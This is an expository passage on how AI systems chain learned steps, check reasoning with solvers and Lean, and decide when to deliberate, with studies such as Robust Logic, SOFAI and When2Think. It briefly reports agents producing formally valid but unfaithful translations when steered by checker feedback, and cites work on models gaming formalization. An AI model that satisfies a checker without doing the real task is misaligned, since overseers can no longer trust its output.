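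Reusing modules can also spread errors. A module can pass every test on one task and still be wrong for the next, like the digit reader that swapped 0 and 1. If such a reader became background knowledge, the next learner would either fail or find a rule that compensates for the swap, and later modules would inherit both the swap and the rule.

Each loop also needs a stopping condition, because nested calls multiply quickly. If every call makes ten more, a tree of depth 3 has 1,111 calls. Zhang and colleagues therefore set a maximum depth, but this doesn't limit the number of calls at each level. They had to add a warning to Qwen3-Coder's instructions because it would otherwise make thousands of calls for basic tasks. A recursive logic program such as "ancestor" stops on a finite family tree because each step moves one generation along it. Similarly, a nested model would be safer if each call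 had to receive a smaller piece of the problem.

The equivalent for a library is a rule for when to stop adding functions. DreamCoder stops when no new function makes the whole collection shorter. Mutual training risks replacing a good network with a worse one, so AlphaGo Zero accepted a new network only if it won at least 55% of 400 games against the current best. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated its network continuously, which worked well in games with exact rules but might be riskier with a noisier signal.

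Finally, the modules need a shared format for what passes between them. "Sorted" was easy to reuse because it takes a list and returns yes or no. Language models follow a format less reliably. Before training Qwen3-8B on recursive runs, Zhang and colleagues found that the larger model had misused the command for giving a final answer in 16% of its turns, and a related command for returning a variable in 13%. Automatically correcting these mistakes made the trained model much better.

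Unclear requests can be as damaging as badly formatted replies. On a set of problems with linked subproblems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7 alone and 50.6 as a recursive model, but its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26.0 to 5.6. Zhang and colleagues then instructed it to split each problem into self-contained questions, leave all the reasoning to the models it called, and check every answer before using it in another question. The overall score rose to 65.6 and the mathematics score to 32.0. When GPT-5.2 worked alone, without separate calls to keep the subproblems apart, similar advice lowered its overall score from 38.7 to 28.6.

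## Keeping long chains of learned steps reliable

When a system builds on its own answers, errors accumulate. Suppose a system has learned two rules, each right in 90 of 100 cases, and the second rule starts from the result of the first. If both rules fail in the same ten cases, the conclusion is right in 90 cases. If they fail in different cases, it may be right in as few as 80.

The general version of this argument is the union bound. If step i goes wrong with probability at most εᵢ, then

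P(at least one of n steps goes wrong) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

The sum counts a bad case once for every step that fails in it, so it can overstate the total but not understate it. The conclusion is right whenever all the steps are right, which gives

P(the conclusion is right) ≥ 1 − (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ)

If each of 50 steps has a 1% error rate, we can guarantee only a 50% chance that all of them are right. If the errors are independent, that chance is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Guaranteeing a 95% chance requires an error rate of at most 0.1% per step.

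Researchers have tried to control this total by learning rules with known error rates, checking the steps with a program, and getting models to find mistakes in their own reasoning.

### Robust Logic

Leslie Valiant introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) learning in 1984. A PAC learner receives random examples and, with high probability, finds a rule whose error rate on new examples from the same source is below a chosen limit. Valiant's *Robust logics* (2000) extended this guarantee to rules about relations between objects, so that a system could apply several learned rules in a row and still limit the error in its conclusions.

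The system works on one scene at a time, a small set of objects and the relations between them. Valiant (2026), in *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, gives the example of a text in which Bob insulted Joe, Sue likes Joe, and Sue took revenge on Bob. With x for Bob, y for Joe and z for Sue, the scene contains three relations between people:

Insulted(x, y), Likes(z, y), Revenges(z, x)

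In *AI Reasoning Systems*, Cheng (2018) treats a scene as a list of truth values, one for each way of applying each relation to the objects. Here the three names, which count as one-place relations, require nine values, and the three two-place relations require 27. Six of these 36 values are true. In most scenes some values are unknown, and the learned rules fill them in.

An ordinary logical rule for this example would be

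Revenges(z, x) ← Insulted(x, y), Likes(z, y)

so that anyone who likes the victim of an insult takes revenge on the person who insulted them. This rule makes no prediction when nobody has insulted anyone. A PAC learner has to be right about cases without revenge as well as cases with it, so it learns an approximate equivalence instead:

Revenges(z, x) ≈ {DoesBadTo(x, y) & Likes(z, y) for some y} or {…} or {…}

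The right-hand side has to cover nearly all the reasons for revenge, so it uses the broader relation "DoesBadTo" and allows alternatives.

The system reasons by applying its rules to the scene, adding the new facts and repeating until nothing changes. Where two rules contradict each other, it leaves the value unknown. The union bound limits the total error to the sum of the errors from every application of every rule. With S rules about pairs of objects and n objects, there are up to S·n² applications. Cheng shows that keeping the error per scene to ε therefore requires an error of at most ε/(S·n²) per rule. For ten rules and a total error of 10%, each rule can be wrong about 0.11% of the time with three objects, but only about 0.001% of the time with 30. The scene must therefore be small, and Valiant compares it to human working memory.

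*Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic* (2019) notes that the guarantee is weaker than classical entailment. The conclusion is only probably right, and only if the rules stay as accurate on updated scenes as they were on the training scenes. This is a strong assumption because once the first rule has added a fact, the second rule works on a partly inferred scene, but its 90% accuracy came from scenes without inferred facts. If the first rule was wrong, the scene may be unlike anything in the training data. Jev had the same problem when it chose well on single decisions but badly over a whole household task.

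### Testing it on news text

In *Knowledge Infusion*, Valiant (2006) proposed using Robust Logic to acquire common sense on a large scale. The same examples can be used to learn many rules at once. To learn N rules with an overall chance of failure δ, it is enough to learn each with a chance of failure δ/N. For many kinds of rule, this increases the number of examples needed only in proportion to the logarithm of N.

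Michael and Valiant (2008) tested the approach on half a million sentences of news text. The task was to predict a deleted word from the rest of its sentence, for 268 target words. They learned one layer of rules, used it to add facts to the scenes, and then learned a second layer from the enriched scenes. When the scenes recorded only the words and their grammatical relations to verbs, the extra layer raised average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.5%. When the scenes also recorded which words were close together, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 80.2%.

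This shows that chaining learned rules can help, but the experiment used only two layers, far fewer than 50. It also shows why the assumption about stable scenes matters. According to Cheng, there were no notable results when the added facts were present only in training or only in testing, because the two sets of scenes then didn't match.

### Recoding text for language models

The full list of truth values becomes impractical for long texts, since a single two-place relation needs ten billion values in a text of 100,000 words. Valiant (2026) proposes a shorter code, the Unary Relational Integracode. Programs first analyse the text's grammar and work out what its pronouns refer to. They then split each two-place relation into two labels, one for each role, and attach these to the words for the people or things involved. For example, "Insulted¹" marks whoever gave the insult and "Insulted²"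 marks whoever received it.

| Word in the text | Labels attached to it |
|---|---|
| Bob | Insulted¹, Revenges² |
| Joe | Insulted², Likes² |
| Sue | Likes¹, Revenges¹ |

The coded text is longer than the original by only a constant factor, perhaps up to ten. The rule about revenge becomes a search for three positions in the text: one with the label Insulted¹, one with both Insulted² and Likes², and one with Likes¹. If all three exist, the system should predict Revenges¹ at the third position and Revenges² at the first. Each choice of positions gives a group of four conditions joined by "and", and the complete rule joins these groups by "or". Valiant proved in 1984 that formulas of this kind are PAC-learnable when the number of conditions per group, k, is fixed.

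Rules that are learnable in this sense can still require a lot of computation. In the worst case, the number of groups grows as Nᵏ for a text of N words. Valiant expects related words to lie close together, which would bring the number nearer to Mᵏ, where M is the largest distance between them. With k = 4, a text of 100,000 words would give 10²⁰ groups in the worst case, while a largest distance of 50 gives about six million. Combining two rules into one raises k and therefore the number of groups.

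The code does not record which Likes¹ belongs with which Likes². If the text adds that Joan likes Bill, Joan's name also gets the label Likes¹, and the formula wrongly predicts that Joan will take revenge on Bob. The formal result therefore covers only scenes in which no relation occurs more than once. Valiant replies that a trained network would learn a different function, and that tests on real text would have shown that it avoids the mistake. As a last resort, the system could make no predictions near repeated relations. The reply is reasonable as engineering, but the proof still does not cover the passages where it would be most useful, since ordinary stories often repeat relations.

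No experiment has yet tested the new code. The 2008 study used Robust Logic with a different encoding, and Valiant states that the proposal needs empirical validation. The proposal's most practical feature may be that the model would output the role labels along with its words, so later runs could use them. A standard language model outputs only the text and discards any relations it computed internally.

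### Translating a problem for a solver

In another approach, a language model only translates the problem into logic, and a solver derives the answer. The solver's steps add no error, however many it takes, so the union bound applies only to the translated sentences. If there are ten of them, each with a 1% chance of error, the answer is right at least 90% of the time.

*Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models…* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) compared this method with ordinary chain of thought, using 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On standard tests with up to about five steps, the solver improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. On artificial problems that needed 14 to 17 steps, the solver method retained 76.7% of its accuracy, compared with 62.2% for chain of thought. The comparison may understate the solver's advantage,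 because the team discarded problems on which a language model's direct answer disagreed with the solver's, which would tend to remove the ones language models find hardest.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, found a larger difference on 240 legal questions that each required a chain of two to four rules. Some questions lacked a link in the middle of the chain, so the conclusion did not follow.

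| Method | Correct, all questions | Correct, questions with a missing link |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 84.6% | 69.2% |
| Chain of thought with the relevant rules supplied | 87.9% | 75.8% |
| Logic-LM, an earlier solver system | 83.3% | 68.3% |
| Language model with solver | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| The same, with restricted premises and two translations that must agree | 97.1% | 98.3% |

Without a solver, the models made nearly all their mistakes on questions with a missing link. In each of the dozen failures that Li and colleagues examined, the model had skipped exactly one step. A solver can't skip steps, but Logic-LM's low score shows that using one is not enough. The model can misread the source, or it can include the desired conclusion among the premises, so that the solver simply derives it from them. Li and colleagues prevent the second error by letting the model write only basic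 facts, not anything the rules are supposed to establish.

### How often the translation is wrong

A formula can be grammatical and still have the wrong meaning. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists typical errors, including using "and" instead of "if", dropping a negation, using "some" instead of "every", and inventing or omitting premises. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) notes that standard parsers and provers do not detect such errors. People make them too. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) cites a finding that about 11% of the original validation set of FOLIO, a widely used collection of sentences with logical translations, contains errors.

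In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) measured how often translations by three small language models, with 4 to 7 billion weights, matched the reference. On three standard tests with simple sentences, between 66% and 74% matched. On long sentences designed to be difficult, only 23% matched, and 43% were not valid formulas.

Clark and Katz built a checker that doesn't rely on a language model. A grammar that linguists wrote by hand produces the possible readings of a sentence, and a solver tests whether the formula a language model wrote for the sentence is equivalent to one of them. A sentence can have several correct readings. For instance, "Every student read a book" may or may not mean that they all read the same one. When the system answered only questions in which every sentence passed this check, all its answers on three tests were right. But it answered only 26%, 57% and 70% of the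 questions, because one unconfirmed sentence blocks the whole question. The checker also needs separate settings for each style of text, so ordinary prose would be much harder to check.

Asking a language model to do the checking works less well. One model accepted 98% of the correct translations of long sentences, but rejected only 5% of the incorrect ones. Translating twice and comparing the results misses errors when a model misreads the sentence the same way both times. Li and colleagues found that two of their five models tended to do this, and with those two the solver system scored 7.9 points lower than the better method without a solver. Having a model recheck each premise against the source helped somewhat on questions about contracts. With DeepSeek, it removed 63 of the 252 wrong answers on which both translations had agreed, but also 51 correct ones.

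### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can check the whole chain. Lean is a program with a small core that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Repeated attempts can therefore make up for a low success rate on long proofs. If a model writes a correct proof in only 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, 500 of them will include at least one correct proof with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%, and Lean will identify it. Without a checker, somebody would have to find the correct proof among hundreds of plausible wrong ones.

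Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which appeared in January 2024, was an early success for this approach. A symbolic engine derives everything it can from a diagram by fixed rules. If that doesn't yield a proof, a language model suggests an extra point or line, and the engine tries again. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, the model might suggest the midpoint of the third side, which divides the triangle into two identical halves. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't produce a false proof. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with ten for the best earlier program.

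AlphaProof, from later that year, writes proofs in Lean and improves through the same kind of loop between network and search as AlphaZero. Together with a new version of AlphaGeometry, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, equivalent to a silver medal. People translated the Olympiad problems into formal language by hand, but a language model had translated the problems used to train AlphaProof. Mistakes in the training translations did little harm, because AlphaProof could still practise on a mistranslated problem.

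By late 2026, models were writing machine-checked proofs of research results. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November both come with Lean versions, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A reader can rely on such a proof without following its steps, after confirming that the formal theorem and its definitions express the intended claim.

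Translation into a formal language can go wrong. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. One was that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The textbook assumes that the matrices are invertible, but the translation lost this assumption. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so a set containing only the zero matrix meets the translated conditions but does not contain the identity. Contradictory conditions are more dangerous, because any conclusion follows from them. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a translation with this defect that only a dedicated test detected.

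An agent built on GPT-5.2, with access to Lean and a search tool, produced valid Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but two language models judged only 57.7% faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that most of this gap came from real errors. Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra produced valid Lean for 94.3% of the statements and Claude Opus 5.5 for 96.0%. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of these translations, but two stronger models reviewed the rejections and attributed only four to translation errors. The true error rates may be higher, because nobody reviewed the translations GPT-5.2 accepted, Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, and both newer models may have seen the textbooks in training.

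### Correcting mistakes while reasoning

A model that writes out its steps can also go back over them. Whether this helps depends on false alarms as well as on the mistakes it finds. Suppose that a step is wrong with probability e, that the model finds and repairs a fraction c of the wrong steps, and that it spoils a fraction f of the right ones. The new error rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

With e = 1%, c = 80% and f = 0.1%, the error rate falls to about 0.3%, and the guarantee over 50 steps rises from 50% to 85%. If f is 2%, the error rate rises to about 2.2%, which is worse than not checking. The more reliable the steps already are, the lower the false alarm rate must be for a check to help. The same effect explains why GPT-5.2 was a poor judge of the newer models' translations. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a judge rejects 10% of correct translations and accepts 10% of wrong ones,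 79% of its rejections are justified when 30% of the translations are wrong, but only 8% when 1% are.

Early tests of self-correction had poor results. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school mathematics problems without telling it which were wrong, and its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5%. But GPT-4 had no special training in checking its work. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained mainly by rewarding correct final answers. During training the model began to write much longer chains of thought, in which it re-examined earlier steps. Its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Self-correction probably contributed, but the model was also learning better methods and taking more steps, and the score does not separate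 these effects.

Extra reasoning doesn't remove every kind of mistake. On the legal questions with a missing link, Li and colleagues allowed the models without a solver two to three times as much reasoning, but the models' accuracy stayed below 80%. A model that skips a step when the conclusion seems obvious may skip it again when it checks its argument.

External feedback can make a large difference. Clark and Katz gave a language model up to three attempts to repair each of 500 translations that their checker had rejected.

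| What the model received | Repaired |
|---|---|
| An instruction to try again | 4.8% |
| A short diagnosis of the error | 22.8% |
| The possible correct readings of the sentence | 62.6% |

In the last case the model had little to do but copy, so 22.8% better measures its ability to correct itself with help. The experiment concerns translation, and a stronger model working on its own chain of thought might do better.

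Feedback also steers a model towards whatever the checker tests. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, access to Lean's error messages raised the share of valid translations by 49 percentage points on average, but the share of faithful ones by only 27. The messages showed the agent errors in its Lean code but not places where it had misread the textbook.

### Why everyday reasoning has no checker

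Checking works best where the rules are exact and the question is easy to state. Mathematics meets both conditions, as does much of software, where a short specification can govern a long program. Tax law comes fairly close. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme) combines a language model with a symbolic solver to calculate what people owe, because errors are costly and somebody may have to audit the result. The rules are already written down, so the main risk is misdescribing the taxpayer's circumstances.

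Medical calculation is similar, but the facts are harder to extract from a patient's notes. When Li and colleagues required two readings of the notes to agree, their system was right on 93–95% of the questions it answered, but it left between a fifth and a third unanswered. Giving the unanswered questions to the same model without the check raised the share of all questions answered correctly to about 90%. This arrangement is sensible if the user can see which answers passed the check.

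Contracts in ordinary English are harder still. On a public test of whether a contract supports a given statement, Li and colleagues' system with DeepSeek scored 70.9%, counting unanswered questions as wrong, while a plain chain of thought scored 79.9%. Several earlier solver systems scored below 20%. One reason is that a solver uses only what somebody has written down. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that a solver labelled many more cases "neither supported nor contradicted" than language models did, because the text lacked the information to decide.

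Everyday questions leave out almost all the premises needed to answer them. Valiant asks whether Aristotle owned a coffee-making machine. Anyone can answer no, but a solver would need to know roughly when Aristotle lived, when people first made such machines, and that nobody can own something that does not yet exist. It would need similar premises for every other question it might be asked. Many commonsense premises also have exceptions. The rule about revenge is an example, since most people who dislike an insult to a friend do nothing about it.

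A program could still check that the answer follows from the premises, but no equivalent of Lean exists for checking the premises themselves. They can only be checked by observing the world, which yields error rates, not proofs. Robust Logic was designed for this kind of knowledge, but its guarantee is weakest for long chains and depends on scenes staying similar as the reasoning proceeds. For now, language models answer such questions with learned steps that nobody can certify, and the most practical protection is to keep the chain short and compare its conclusions with new observations along the way.

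## Deciding when to deliberate

Deliberation takes time, and a longer chain of steps has more places to go wrong, so a machine with both kinds of module needs a rule for when to use the slow one. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out the classic principle in 1991: compute further only if the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than the time it takes. The value of further computation is

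V = (expected quality after deliberating) − (expected quality of the fast answer) − (cost of time)

Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If the fast answer is right with probability p, deliberation is right with probability q, and the time costs c, then

V = q − p − c

With q = 0.95 and c = 0.05, deliberation pays only when p is below 0.90.

Because p is unknown, the machine has to rely on the reactive module's confidence. If the module's confidence is 0.95 but it is right only 70% of the time, the machine calculates V as −0.05 and never deliberates, although the true value is +0.20. The opposite error does less harm in this example. If the module's confidence is 0.70 but it is right 95% of the time, the machine deliberates unnecessarily and loses 0.05 per problem.

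The fast module's confidence must also separate right answers from wrong ones, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. If a perfectly calibrated module assigns 0.70 confidence to every answer, the machine deliberates on everything and averages 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If low confidence picked out exactly the wrong answers, the machine could deliberate on only that 30% and average 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.97. This assumes that deliberation works equally well on the problems the fast module gets wrong, which is optimistic, since they are probably harder.

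Estimating V also takes time. In De Neys's account, people avoid most of the calculation by using only the disagreement between their intuitions to decide when to switch to deliberation. Engineers have tried a quick check followed by a fuller one, and have also trained models to decide when to deliberate.

### SOFAI

SOFAI, short for Slow and Fast AI, grew out of Booch and colleagues' research agenda. *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes fast solvers, which use only past experience, and slow solvers, which reason or search. A metacognitive module monitors the solvers and arbitrates between them, using a model of the world and a model of self. The model of self records every past decision, the solver that made it and how well it turned out. A fast solver always answers first, and a slow solver runs only if the metacognitive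 module calls it.

In the main experiment, SOFAI crosses a grid one move at a time towards a goal whose position it doesn't know. Each move costs 4 points, reaching the goal earns 10, and breaking a constraint, for instance by entering a forbidden cell, costs 50. The fast solver usually picks the move with the best record from the current cell. The slow solver switches its attention back and forth between safety and speed, building up a preference for each move until one passes a threshold. For every move, the metacognitive module goes through these steps:

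1. It takes the fast solver's move and stated confidence. It sets its trust to that confidence or to the share of the solver's past moves that broke no constraint, whichever is lower.
2. If trust is above a risk-aversion setting, and the run so far is going about as well as usual, it accepts the move.
3. Otherwise, it divides the slow solver's expected time by the time remaining. A result above 1 means that there isn't enough time, so it accepts the move.
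4. If there is enough time, it calls the slow solver when the expected gain in reward is at least the cost from step 3, minus a correction called "reflection". Occasionally it chooses at random instead, to gain experience with both solvers.

Step 1 protects against overconfidence. If a solver reports 0.95 confidence but only 70% of its moves have been clean, its trust is set to 0.70.

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* describes how SOFAI derives the reflection term by replaying past runs. After every 25 runs, SOFAI pauses and takes the most recent fifth of its stored runs. It keeps each one up to the first fast move and rebuilds the rest with the slow solver. If the rebuilt runs score better, the reflection term makes deliberation more likely from then on.

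The results below are for a fast solver that moves at random a quarter of the time. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues later reran the experiment on a newer computer.

| | Reward, first experiment | Time, first experiment | Reward, rerun | Time, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | −453 | 1 ms | −503 | 2 ms |
| Slow solver alone | −208 | 236 ms | −158 | 101 ms |
| SOFAI | −122 | 70 ms | −196 | 34 ms |

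The paper concludes from the first experiment that SOFAI makes better decisions than either solver alone. In the rerun, however, the slow solver earned more than SOFAI. Ten random grids are a small sample, so it is unclear which of the two earns more. The time saving is more reliable, since SOFAI took about a third of the slow solver's time in both experiments.

SOFAI also adapted to the quality of its fast solver. When the fast solver moved completely at random, SOFAI kept using the slow solver for most moves. When the fast solver never moved at random, SOFAI came to rely mainly on it after about 150 runs. Raising risk aversion from 0 to 1 increased the slow solver's share of moves from 22% to 34% and cut broken constraints per run from 1.75 to 0.94.

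### Accepting a plan that is good enough

*Fast and Slow Planning* (Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues, 2023) applies SOFAI to problems that require a sequence of actions to reach a set of goals. Arbitration is easier here because the metacognitive module can simulate a proposed plan and count the goals it meets.

The quick check multiplies the fast solver's confidence by the average share of goals that its earlier plans met, and passes if the result is at least 0.6. With a confidence of 0.8 and a past average of 0.7, the result is 0.56, so the fuller check begins. A plan that meets fewer than half its goals goes straight to the slow planner if there is time. For any other plan, the module calls the slow planner if

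1 − 0.4 × cost > (share of goals the plan meets) × (past average)

where the cost is again the slow planner's expected time divided by the time remaining. If the slow planner would need half the remaining time and the plan meets 75% of its goals, the left side is 0.80 and the right side about 0.53, so the slow planner runs.

The slow planner alone solved 586 of 700 block-stacking problems, with a limit of 60 seconds each. The best version of SOFAI solved 671, but the average time rose from 12.3 to 18.5 seconds. On 240 problems about what several agents know of one another's knowledge, SOFAI increased the number solved from 149 to 222 and reduced the average time from 42.7 to 14.5 seconds.

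Fabiano and colleagues counted a problem as solved if the plan met about half of the problem's goals. A version whose fast solver picked an old plan at random solved 181 of the 240 problems, 32 more than the slow planner alone, so much of the gain came from accepting partial plans. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* reports later tests in which plans had to meet every goal. Combining the solvers still helped where the slow planner tended to run out of time, as in block stacking, but it helped little on simpler problems that the slow planner already solved quickly.

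### Teaching a language model how much to think

Language models that reason before answering often write long chains of thought for easy problems (overthinking) and sometimes stop too early on hard ones (underthinking). In *When2Think*, Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained one model to choose both whether to reason and for how long, with no separate metacognitive module.

They started with a small model of 1.5 billion weights and about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A reference model first attempted each problem 16 times, which gave a success rate and an average length τ in tokens. In training, half of the new attempts began with a chain of thought and half skipped it. The reward for each attempt was

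r = v(1 + 0.05λ) − α

Here v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is 0.9 times the reference success rate. For an attempt without thinking, λ is 1. For one with thinking that used T tokens, it is

λ = exp(−αT/τ)

The term 0.05λ is a bonus for brevity, which only right answers earn.

| Bonus for a right answer | No thinking | Thinking, average length | Thinking, twice the average length |
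|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem (reference solved 16 of 16) | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Hard problem (reference solved 2 of 16) | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.040 |

Extra length is penalized more on easy problems than on hard ones, but always less than a wrong answer. Suppose the model gets an easy problem right 95% of the time when it thinks for an average length. Skipping the thinking then gives a higher average reward only if the quick answer is right more than about 92% of the time. This threshold is like the 0.90 in the first example, except that the model learns when it applies by trial and error.

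| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, easiest level | 92.1% | 95.8% | 1,199 | 619 |
| MATH-500, hardest level | 71.0% | 70.7% | 6,830 | 4,554 |
| GSM-Plus | 79.4% | 85.7% | 590 | 1,052 |
| AIME 2024 | 46.0% | 56.0% | 14,195 | 10,236 |

For the last two tests, a problem counts as solved if any of three attempts is right. GSM-Plus contains school problems with altered numbers or distracting details, and the original model had reasoned too little on them. On MATH-500, the share of attempts with a chain of thought rose from about 20% at the easiest level to over 70% at the hardest. On the AIME competition problems, the model always reasoned, so the saving came entirely from shorter chains.

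Other methods saved more tokens but lost accuracy on hard problems. AdaptThink, which learns only whether to reason, used 2,525 tokens on the hardest level of MATH-500, but its accuracy fell by 5.8 points. LC-R1, which compresses chains of thought, lost 11.7 points.

Part of When2Think's improvement probably came from the additional training on mathematics, not from better control of effort. DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting point on the same problems but without a bonus for brevity, scored 58.0% on AIME 2024 with 8,473 tokens, which was both more accurate and shorter than When2Think. When2Think's advantage is clearest on easy problems, where it used half as many tokens as DeepScaleR. Skipping the chain of thought also barely carried over to subjects outside mathematics, where the model reasoned at least 97% of the time on average, even on easy questions.

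Commercial models give users some of this control. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has four effort settings: low, medium, high and max. At the default, high, the model reasons at length only when that seems useful. Anthropic warned at release that the model could overthink simple tasks, and advised developers to choose medium if that happened. The setting in effect lets users indicate how much they mind waiting and paying, which the model can't infer from the problem alone.

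### Switching on doubt or on failure

When a model plays a game or drives on a road, the situation changes while it thinks, unlike in a conversation or a mathematics test. The drawbacks of thinking longer then include whatever happens in the meantime, and the answer may be out of date when it arrives.

*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) studied when to deliberate in the shooting game Doom. A fast System One model, similar to Jev, chose a command every half second. When a gate triggered it, a reasoning model looked at the game and wrote a short thought with a plan, which replaced the fast model's choices for a while. The game continued while the reasoning model worked.

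Bailo first tested the fast models on 600 saved situations with no time limit, and passed the 30% of decisions with the lowest confidence to the reasoning model. The benefit depended on sensitivity, which is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with 0.5 being no better than guessing.

| Fast model | Accuracy alone | Calibration error | Sensitivity | Accuracy after passing on 30% |
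|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Kev 9B | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The most accurate model gained the least, no more than if it had handed over decisions at random. The best-calibrated models, with a calibration error of 0.10, had a sensitivity of only about 0.7. The base version of Laya matched the reasoning model's solo score of 0.69 while handing it fewer than a third of the decisions. Laya's confidence depended mainly on the kind of situation. It was high in fights, which Laya handled well, and low when Laya should have headed for the exit, which it never did. Within one kind of situation, its confidence did not indicate which answers were wrong. Laya's gain also halved when Bailo shuffled the order of the options.

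Bailo then compared gates in live play. An uncertainty gate opened when confidence stayed low for three decisions in a row. A progress gate opened when the player was stuck, kept failing or repeating commands, or had found nothing new for 15 seconds. The figures are averages over three games of three minutes each.

| Version | Areas visited | Doors opened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model alone | 77 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
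| Uncertainty gate | 66 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Progress gate | 83 | 8.7 | 1.7 |
| Both gates | 83 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| Both gates, always "explore" instead of reasoning | 83 | 9.7 | 2.7 |

No version reached the exit. A fixed command to explore covered as much ground as the reasoning model's plans, so the reasoning added little except perhaps a lower risk of dying, and three games are too few to be sure even of that. The plans were typically based on a view of the game that was 9 to 29 seconds old. The reasoning model had also been told that some doors need keys, and it often concluded that an ordinary closed door was locked. Better timing wouldn't fix this mistake, because the game description lacked the information to rule it out.

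### Running both parts all the time

A machine can avoid deciding when to switch between fast and slow thinking by keeping both running. *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024) tested one such design, Talker-Reasoner, as a sleep coach. The Talker replies to the user at once, while the Reasoner plans, calls tools and updates a record of the user's goals, habits and sleep problems. The Talker uses whatever version of the record is in memory.

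Replying without waiting for the Reasoner works well when the Talker is getting to know the user but badly when the user wants a detailed plan. In one conversation, a user asked for a plan to deal with noise and light. The Reasoner's record still placed the conversation in its opening phase, so the Talker improvised a plan and suggested blackout curtains against noise. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore make the Talker wait whenever the record indicates the planning phase. But the Talker relies on the Reasoner to update that record, so the signal to wait can arrive too late, as it did here. The paper gives only example conversations and does not measure how often this happens.

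Robot controllers often run the two parts at fixed rates. In GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots that NVIDIA released in 2025, a vision-language network interprets the camera images and the instruction about 10 times a second, and a smaller network produces motor commands 120 times a second. The fast part has to run continuously because a robot can't stop balancing while it works out what to pick up. NVIDIA calls the slower network System 2 and the faster one System 1, but the slower network also processes each image in a single pass, so by the test of counting steps both are reactive. Fixed rates suit such a system because each slow update takes a predictable time, unlike a chain of thought, which can take one second or thirty.

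### Training under time pressure

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a single language model to balance thinking and acting in two simple games, Frogger and Snake. The game advanced after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the model had chosen a move. This number started at 1,600 and was gradually reduced during training. The model received new views of the game while it was reasoning, so that it could revise its choice of move.

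They compared this model with one that had learned while the game waited and another that had to act within a fixed token budget. None of the models had trained on the Frogger task below, in which a frog must cross a road and return.

| | Won, 400 tokens per update | Won, 50 tokens per update | Main cause of failure at 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained while the game waited | 49.2% | 0% | Acting too late (100%) |
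| Fixed budget | 97.2% | 24.2% | Choosing a bad move (75.8%) |
| Trained under time pressure | 94.6% | 69.3% | Acting too late (19.0%) |

The model trained with the game paused during its thinking never chose a bad move here, but it was often still thinking when a car hit the frog. The fixed budget prevented late moves but led to bad ones. Only the third model learned when using a few more tokens was worth the risk of moving too late.

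Schneider and colleagues also tested AgileThinker, in which one process reasons continuously and another acts on its unfinished reasoning. It averaged 18% of the available reward on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 83% for the model trained under time pressure. The comparison doesn't show which design is better, because AgileThinker used the model trained with the game paused while it reasoned. Training under time pressure also requires a simulator whose speed the trainers can control, and they can't slow down the physical world for a robot.

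### Choosing between the designs

| Design | What starts deliberation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Switching on uncertainty | Low confidence | Misses confident mistakes |
| Switching on events | A failed action or lack of progress | Starts only after something has gone wrong |
| Running both parts continuously | Nothing; it never stops | Uses more computation, and the fast part may act on old conclusions |
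| One model trained to choose | A learned habit | May not carry over to tasks unlike the training |

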